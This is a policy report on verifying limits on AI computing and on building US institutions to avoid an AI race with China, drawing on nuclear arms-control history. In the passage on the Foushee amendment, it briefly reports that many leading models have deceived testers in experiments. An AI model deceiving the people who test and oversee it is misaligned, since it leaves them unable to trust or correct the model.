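*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) looks for such sites in American electricity data. Sixteen H100s with cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households. They also run day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power when they are closed. A utility could therefore easily spot a site with its own meter. Utilities also have experience with stolen power. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing it at about 4,000 sites of roughly this size. The local utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent after comparing the power it sent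 out with the power its meters recorded.

A careful cheater would hide the chips behind the meter of a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much electricity. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could hide 16 chips this way. If *k* of *N* possible places contain hidden chips, and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

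1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

Finishing a run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations within two years would take about 131 of these sites. Inspectors who made about 2,650 visits a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding one. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so that many visits is feasible.

Random inspections are less able to enforce stricter limits because smaller training runs need fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. By the same arithmetic, two hidden sites could pass that limit in two years, and inspectors would have to visit about 91,000 places a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of them.

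The chance of being caught also has to be high enough to deter cheating. Parshall points out that a rational government will cheat if that chance is below *gain*/(*gain* + *penalty*). If a government values a secret lead in AI nine times as much as it fears the penalty, inspectors would need at least a 90 percent chance of catching it. Advocates of winning think superintelligence would be extremely valuable, so on their view the required chance would be very high. Deterring China would then take both better monitoring and a penalty its leaders feared.

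This assumes inspectors can trust the electricity data. The American government could probably use the method to police its own companies. In China, state-owned companies run the grid, so a government that wanted to cheat could alter the records before foreign inspectors saw them.

### Watching a declared data center

Monitors could also measure power use to check what chips are doing at a site they know about. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together for about a second and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Chips that answer users' questions don't follow a shared rhythm like this.

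*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following that rhythm with a meter on the building's power supply. The operator would not control the meter, which would record total power use but not the data or code. When operators did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

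Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide training from the meter. Only one worked well, varying the amount of work in each step enormously. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, a model trained this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computing as a normally trained one to learn equally well.

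These results come from simulated power readings, not a real data center, and other computing work with a similar pattern of power use could also set off the alarm. The approach still suits rivals who distrust each other, because a simple meter reveals much less than an inspector with access to the computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests adding cameras and comparing buildings with their plans, as nuclear inspectors do. This could reveal a hidden room full of chips, but the paper acknowledges that training spread over many small sites remains a challenge.

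### Progress that needs no extra chips

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms currently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and the number of inspections needed to catch a hidden run would rise ninefold. Parshall also gives a rate of 1.5 times a year under a treaty like MIRI's, and the same reduction in operations would then take almost six years. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would leave monitors with no distinctive hardware to count.

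This is the strongest technical argument against relying on a treaty that limits computing. Such a treaty could still give governments several years to work on controlling AI. But they would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make the limit harder to enforce.

Satellites cannot photograph algorithms, so intelligence agencies would have to rely on informants, intercepted messages, hiring, and research papers. A sudden stop in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Chinese AI companies now publish a great deal. If their best researchers stopped publishing and the companies stopped releasing their leading models, American analysts would have an early warning, with little effort, that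 China had begun to race. Chinese analysts could watch American companies in the same way, though most of these already keep their best models and methods secret.

### Who would do the checking

American and Chinese intelligence agencies could count each other's largest data centers from space without permission. Detecting anything smaller, or gathering more detail, would require the host country's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own territory.

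China does not reject inspections on principle. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times, including civilian factories whose chemicals could also be used to make weapons. The treaty applies the same rules to American companies, which fits China's demand that Washington regulate its own AI developers first.

But a list of China's data centers would also be a list of targets. An American officer planning sabotage under the MAIM proposal would want much the same information as an inspector checking whether China had kept its word. Beijing would probably refuse to provide it unless the United States first promised not to attack, as Mazarr suggests, and even then might not believe the promise. International inspectors who reported only violations would reduce this problem, but Washington would learn less.

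Most of this research would not help with the promises that Trump and Xi have already discussed. A power meter can reveal a training run but not whether a person approves each strike, and a drone that needs approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Intelligence agencies could learn more from military exercises. If Chinese drones kept choosing targets after jamming had cut their radio links, American listening stations might detect this, much as earlier ones recorded Soviet missile tests.

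## Who could change the mission, and what would make the change last

Intelligence analysts will look for signs of Chinese restraint only if told to, and commanders will rarely hold back a working weapon without an order. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office and said that its mission would stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). To change the mission, a sponsor would need the power to impose the change and a way to make it last after leaving office. American nuclear decisions in 1963, 1967 and 1991 are a guide to what the change might require giving up, who would have to agree and how long it might take.

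### What the Joint Chiefs wanted for a test ban

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in Moscow to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and many senators wanted to hear from the Joint Chiefs of Staff first. In June the chiefs had opposed a ban on all tests unless it exempted blasts too small to detect and provided for inspections, according to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963).

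The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained their view of the narrower treaty in *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They could accept a ban if the Soviet Union would not gain an important lead that the United States could never overcome, if successful cheating would not seriously affect the military balance, and if the United States could withdraw easily. A treaty that failed either of the first two conditions would need to bring enough other benefits to compensate.

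By the chiefs' own account, this treaty fell short. The Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs, and the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere. But the chiefs had never much wanted such bombs, and they thought the treaty might divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

In return for supporting the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for four safeguards: an "aggressive" program of underground tests, modern laboratories that could keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better ways to detect Soviet violations. They worried most that "a euphoria in the West" would weaken the country's willingness to pay for defense. Kennedy promised the safeguards in writing to Senate leaders, and in September the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

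The safeguards outlasted Kennedy by decades because the chiefs kept checking on them. Their fifteenth status report, sent to the defense secretary in 1977, rated support for underground testing and the laboratories as only "marginally adequate", according to a declassified Department of Defense chronology.

The treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet tests, but the arms race continued. The United States then conducted more than 700 underground tests. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

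The threshold from the trust dilemma, L/(L + G), helps explain both results. The safeguards reduced L, the loss from holding back alone, because good laboratories and a test site kept ready would help the United States catch up if Moscow broke the treaty. If they cut L from 2 to 0.5 while G stayed at 1, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. But heavy underground testing reduced G, the gain from holding back together. If G then fell to 0.25, the threshold would rise back to 2/3.

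If the Pentagon had to accept a limit on AI weapons, it would probably ask for continued research, a right to withdraw, and money in return. Some of what it asked for, such as test ranges and better intelligence on Chinese systems, would be worth funding even without a limit. However, a promise to race harder in everything the limit did not cover could cancel out the limit's benefits.

A president can also give the military what it wants in exchange for supporting a treaty and still not get the treaty. In the 1990s President Clinton offered another set of safeguards in return for support for a ban on all nuclear tests. The safeguards included an expensive program to maintain old warheads without exploding them. The Joint Chiefs supported the ban, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the laboratories kept their program.

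### McNamara's speech against his own program

Defense secretaries have more direct power over weapons than the Joint Chiefs do, but they can still lose disputes over them. By 1966 the chiefs unanimously wanted to build a defense against Soviet missiles, and Congress had voted money for it that the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had not requested. McNamara expected the Soviet Union to respond by adding warheads, which would cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. In June 1967 he and President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to agree to limit missile defenses, but Kosygin saw nothing wrong with defending one's own country.

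On September 18, 1967, McNamara gave a speech in San Francisco about how each superpower's weapons provoked the other's. He warned of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons and argued that a large missile defense, costing perhaps $40 billion, would only start another round of the arms race. Then he announced that the United States would build a limited system, for about $5 billion, against the small missile force that China might have in the 1970s.

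Johnson faced an election the next year and did not want Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country undefended. Morton Halperin later described the limited system as a compromise that gave the chiefs and Congress something without completely overruling McNamara.

McNamara's alternative to missile defense also contributed to the arms race. He preferred to overwhelm Soviet defenses with multiple-warhead missiles, which the Soviet Union later copied.

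His argument had more success after he left office in February 1968. Many people objected when the Army began choosing sites for nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. President Nixon redesigned the system to protect missile silos, and in August 1969 it survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. By then Soviet leaders had become interested in limits. A 1972 treaty limited each country to two defended sites, later reduced to one. The only American site closed in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

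Supporters of the antiballistic missile system say it gave Nixon something to trade, so McNamara's failure to stop it may have helped produce the treaty he wanted. That is possible, but the system also cost several billion dollars and led to many more warheads. Similarly, a defense secretary who thought a drone program would provoke China might persuade scientists, part of the Senate and eventually Beijing, but would lose the immediate decision if the president feared looking weak.

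### Bush's order of 1991

President George H. W. Bush acted much faster than Kennedy or Johnson. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, he asked his advisers in early September for new ideas on nuclear weapons. On September 27 he announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range land missiles, and that the Navy would take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He needed no treaty or vote in Congress. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and by July 1992 these American weapons were back in the United States.

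Bush gave the military almost nothing in return for these nuclear weapons, because it had largely lost interest in them, including the Army's troublesome shells. For the Navy, they took up space and training time and made it difficult to visit some allied ports. Bush also kept the weapons the services valued most, including the long-range missiles on submarines and some bombs for aircraft in Europe.

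Neither country inspected the other's withdrawals, and American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some weapons it promised to eliminate. Bush's method was quick partly because he did not wait for a way to check compliance.

No law required later presidents to keep Bush's promises, but no president has brought back nuclear artillery. The government took the shells apart, and the Army stopped training crews to fire them. Rebuilding the shells would be expensive, and the Army has not asked to do it.

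The naval part of the initiative has lasted less well. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for ships or submarines. President Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding the program and in December 2023 required it by law. Congress can use legislation to make a weapon program last, just as advocates of restraint often want it to do for restraint.

A president could limit some military AI as quickly as Bush withdrew the shells. For example, Trump could turn the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement into an order to commanders. But the Pentagon could keep a copy of any software it withdrew and reinstall it in an afternoon. An order would probably last longer if it also required the services to buy drones without the processors needed to choose targets, and to stop training crews to let drones choose them.

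### What Congress has ordered

In December 2025 Congress required the Pentagon to prepare for AI much more capable than today's. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, required the secretary to set up a committee on the subject by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. Other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence.

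The committee has to forecast progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing it. It must plan guardrails that keep people in charge and let them override AI. It also has to assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and find ways to counter their AI.

Congress did not ask the committee how American programs might lead China to move faster, or what limits might suit both countries. It also did not make the under secretary for policy a member, although that official's staff hold the Pentagon's talks with China. Hegseth can add someone from that office.

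Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. The committee must meet at least every three months, publish an unclassified report by January 31, 2027, and close at the end of that year. If its senior members are too busy, they could send subordinates who will write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. By June 30, 2026, the Pentagon had not said publicly whether the committee existed or had met, and no meeting appears to have been made public since. The law did not require an announcement, so the committee may be working quietly. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing, but the letter focused on competition with China.

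Other parts of the same law deal with AI the Pentagon already uses. By June 2027, one team must develop a standard way to assess models, and it must use it on the department's major systems by January 2028. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so the first assessments could arrive long after the Pentagon has replaced the models they cover. The law also counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues note that a very powerful system might have far fewer.

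Two House members from North Carolina proposed going further in the act for fiscal 2027. Their *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and a team to monitor China's progress. The team would have looked for ways to keep the United States in the lead, but also for "strategies to avoid or mitigate national security threats from such competition". That clause comes close to a race-avoidance task, but the amendment would also have had the Pentagon study whether to build AGI in a secure project of its own, the kind of project *The Manhattan Trap* warns against.

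*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would have banned Pentagon spending on systems that the secretary found too hard to control. It would also have banned any advanced system able to deceive the people responsible for it or improve itself substantially without permission. Read literally, this could have ruled out most leading models, since many have deceived testers in experiments. A secretary would then have had to stop using the technology or interpret the ban very narrowly, and there is good reason to expect the latter.

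Lawmakers in both chambers were mostly asking the Pentagon to race more carefully. The House bill, which passed in July by 219 votes to 206, included a program to record and fix AI failures across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee combined its rules for autonomous weapons with an order to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", Breaking Defense reported.

Negotiators released a final text of 4,110 pages on December 8, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026) lists neither North Carolina amendment in the part of the bill where its sponsor wanted it, though negotiators may have moved some of the language elsewhere.

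### Britain's offer

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

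Restraint should be easier for Britain than for the United States or China. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it, and few people expect the British government to build the most powerful AI first. In the trust dilemma, L is small for a country with no lead to lose. Writing the rules may also give Britain influence that it could not gain by racing.

British governments have pushed for arms control agreements before. In 1963 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan pressed Kennedy to keep trying for a test ban. In 1968 British diplomats proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, more than a year before Nixon gave up the American ones. Both ideas became treaties once Washington and Moscow wanted them. Britain could similarly draft an agreement on AI incidents or independent testing in case American and Chinese leaders become interested.

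But Britain's defense institutions are still competing. The government's 2025 defense review put AI and autonomous systems at the center of its plans for the armed forces, mainly because of Russia. Britain also depends on American intelligence and weapons, which makes it reluctant to oppose Washington openly. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris.

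Burnham's committee is strong because the prime minister chairs it and can usually overrule the defense ministry. But it has no basis in statute, so the next prime minister could abolish it without asking Parliament. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 article in Business Quarter, Burnham wants to agree on international principles before passing a British AI law. A law would make the policy more likely to outlast his time in office and would show other countries that Britain was willing to accept the rules it proposed.

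### Four places to put the mission

If an American president or Congress adopted race-avoidance, some organization would have to carry it out. The main options differ in how much legislation they would need and how close they would be to the people making decisions.

| Design | Law | Money and staff | Authority | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program inside the Pentagon | A statute that names its duties and its home | Its own budget line and about 200 people, like the civilian harm program at its peak | A formal part in weapons reviews | Waivers and staff cuts |
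| Monitoring by intelligence agencies | A required yearly estimate | A small team within existing budgets | Direct access to the president and Congress, but none over weapons | Reports that mention only threats |
| White House office | None, though a statute would help | Up to 75 people, like the national cyber director's office | The president's support in disputes | A new president closes it |
| Independent agency | A founding statute | Its own appropriation and about 200 people, like the old arms control agency | Access to weapons plans and company models | Hostile appointees or empty posts |

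### Inside the Pentagon

A Pentagon program could influence weapons through reviews that already exist. Under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, senior officials normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before anyone uses it. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The program could give them an assessment of how China would probably respond to the weapon and whether a different design would worry China less.

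The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need", and in a race almost any need looks urgent. Since the 2026 act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and explain why. That helps, but Basumallik and colleagues would also require notice when the Pentagon extends a waiver, because a temporary exception could otherwise last for years.

The program could probably find willing staff. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, describes a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. The survey is not evidence that their superiors want a new mission.

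The threat reduction program became easier to run once it had its own budget, but it never told an armed service to give up a weapon. A program that did would quickly make enemies. Congress could protect it by requiring a minimum number of staff and specific work, such as an assessment of every new autonomous weapon, so that a secretary couldn't satisfy the law with a nearly empty office.

The Pentagon could also use its contracts to require companies to report dangerous behavior in any model they sell to it and to provide early access for testing. But these terms would not cover models that companies keep for their own research, and companies may keep their most advanced models in-house for months.

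### Intelligence agencies as monitors

Congress could most easily give the race-avoidance mission to the intelligence agencies. It has already written the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into law, and in the 2026 act told the center to produce guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to Lawfare. Proposals published by With Honor (2026), a group that supports veterans in Congress, would add progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military. The Pentagon could also use that report to assess whether China was racing or holding back.

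The intelligence agencies could not determine on their own whether there is a race. That depends partly on what American companies are doing, and American law restricts spying on them for good reasons. The companies would have to supply the information, or another agency would have to collect it. Otherwise a president might see detailed reports on Chinese laboratories and very little on the American projects that alarm Beijing.

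A monitoring mission would also be easy to ignore, because analysts can't delay a program. The current director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has a conflict of interest because he also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and a finding that China was not racing could weaken the case for that job.

### A White House office

The Super Intelligence Force is a test of how much a White House body can do without a law authorizing it. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Its four leaders, who all already have demanding jobs, answer to Trump and his chief of staff. One of them, Emil Michael, led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. Another chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating two of the companies the group is supposed to work with.

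The White House can bring companies together quickly, as it did for the voluntary safety standards in September. But Stan notes that the one-page accord has no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing. Clayton may now let the industry form its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would have the technical knowledge the government lacks, but its members would be competitors who benefit from the race, and none of them would have a duty to consider how China might react.

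A White House office for race-avoidance would be most useful when a president already wanted restraint and needed to move fast, as Bush did in 1991. Goodby and Koplow suggested that a presidential assistant could draw on staff from the Pentagon's threat reduction agency and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. This arrangement would solve the shortage of experts, as long as the departments sent good people.

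Congress can make a White House office harder to abolish by creating it in law, but it can't make a president listen to the adviser who runs it. The defense act for fiscal 2021 created a national cyber director, whom the Senate must confirm, and allowed the director up to 75 staff. But the first director took office in July 2021 with almost no money, and Congress did not provide a proper budget until November.

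### An independent agency

An independent agency would be the hardest of the four to create and the hardest to close quietly. The arms control agency survived until 1999, but Goodby and Koplow recall that presidents repeatedly filled its senior posts with people skeptical of arms control or openly hostile to it. A new agency would need to be able to do useful work even under a director who disliked its purpose.

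One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency that Congress created in 1988 to advise the Energy Department on safety at its nuclear weapons plants. The board can't shut plants down, but its staff can inspect them, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. In 2018 the department issued an order that limited the board's access to some sites and information, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's rights in law. An AI agency with the same powers could recommend against a weapon and require the defense secretary to give reasons, in a classified reply if necessary.

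By 2025, however, the board had too few members for a quorum because presidents and the Senate had not filled its seats. Congress could let an AI agency's career staff publish findings when the top posts were empty, although a determined president could still cut the staff.

Private companies would be a bigger problem for this agency than they were for its predecessor. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission, a government body, made every American nuclear weapon, so Kennedy could limit testing by giving it an order. Private companies build the most capable AI systems, so an agency that could influence only the Pentagon would leave them out. To restrain them, it would need the right to examine unreleased models and, in extreme cases, the power to delay a training run or a release.

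Those powers would turn an adviser on foreign policy into a regulator of one of the country's richest industries. Companies would have good reason to lobby over the agency's appointments, offer jobs to its experts and dispute its findings in court. They could also tell every new president that the agency was helping China. Congress could reduce some of this pressure by banning staff from working for the companies for a few years after leaving, but the ban would make it harder to hire people who understand the models.
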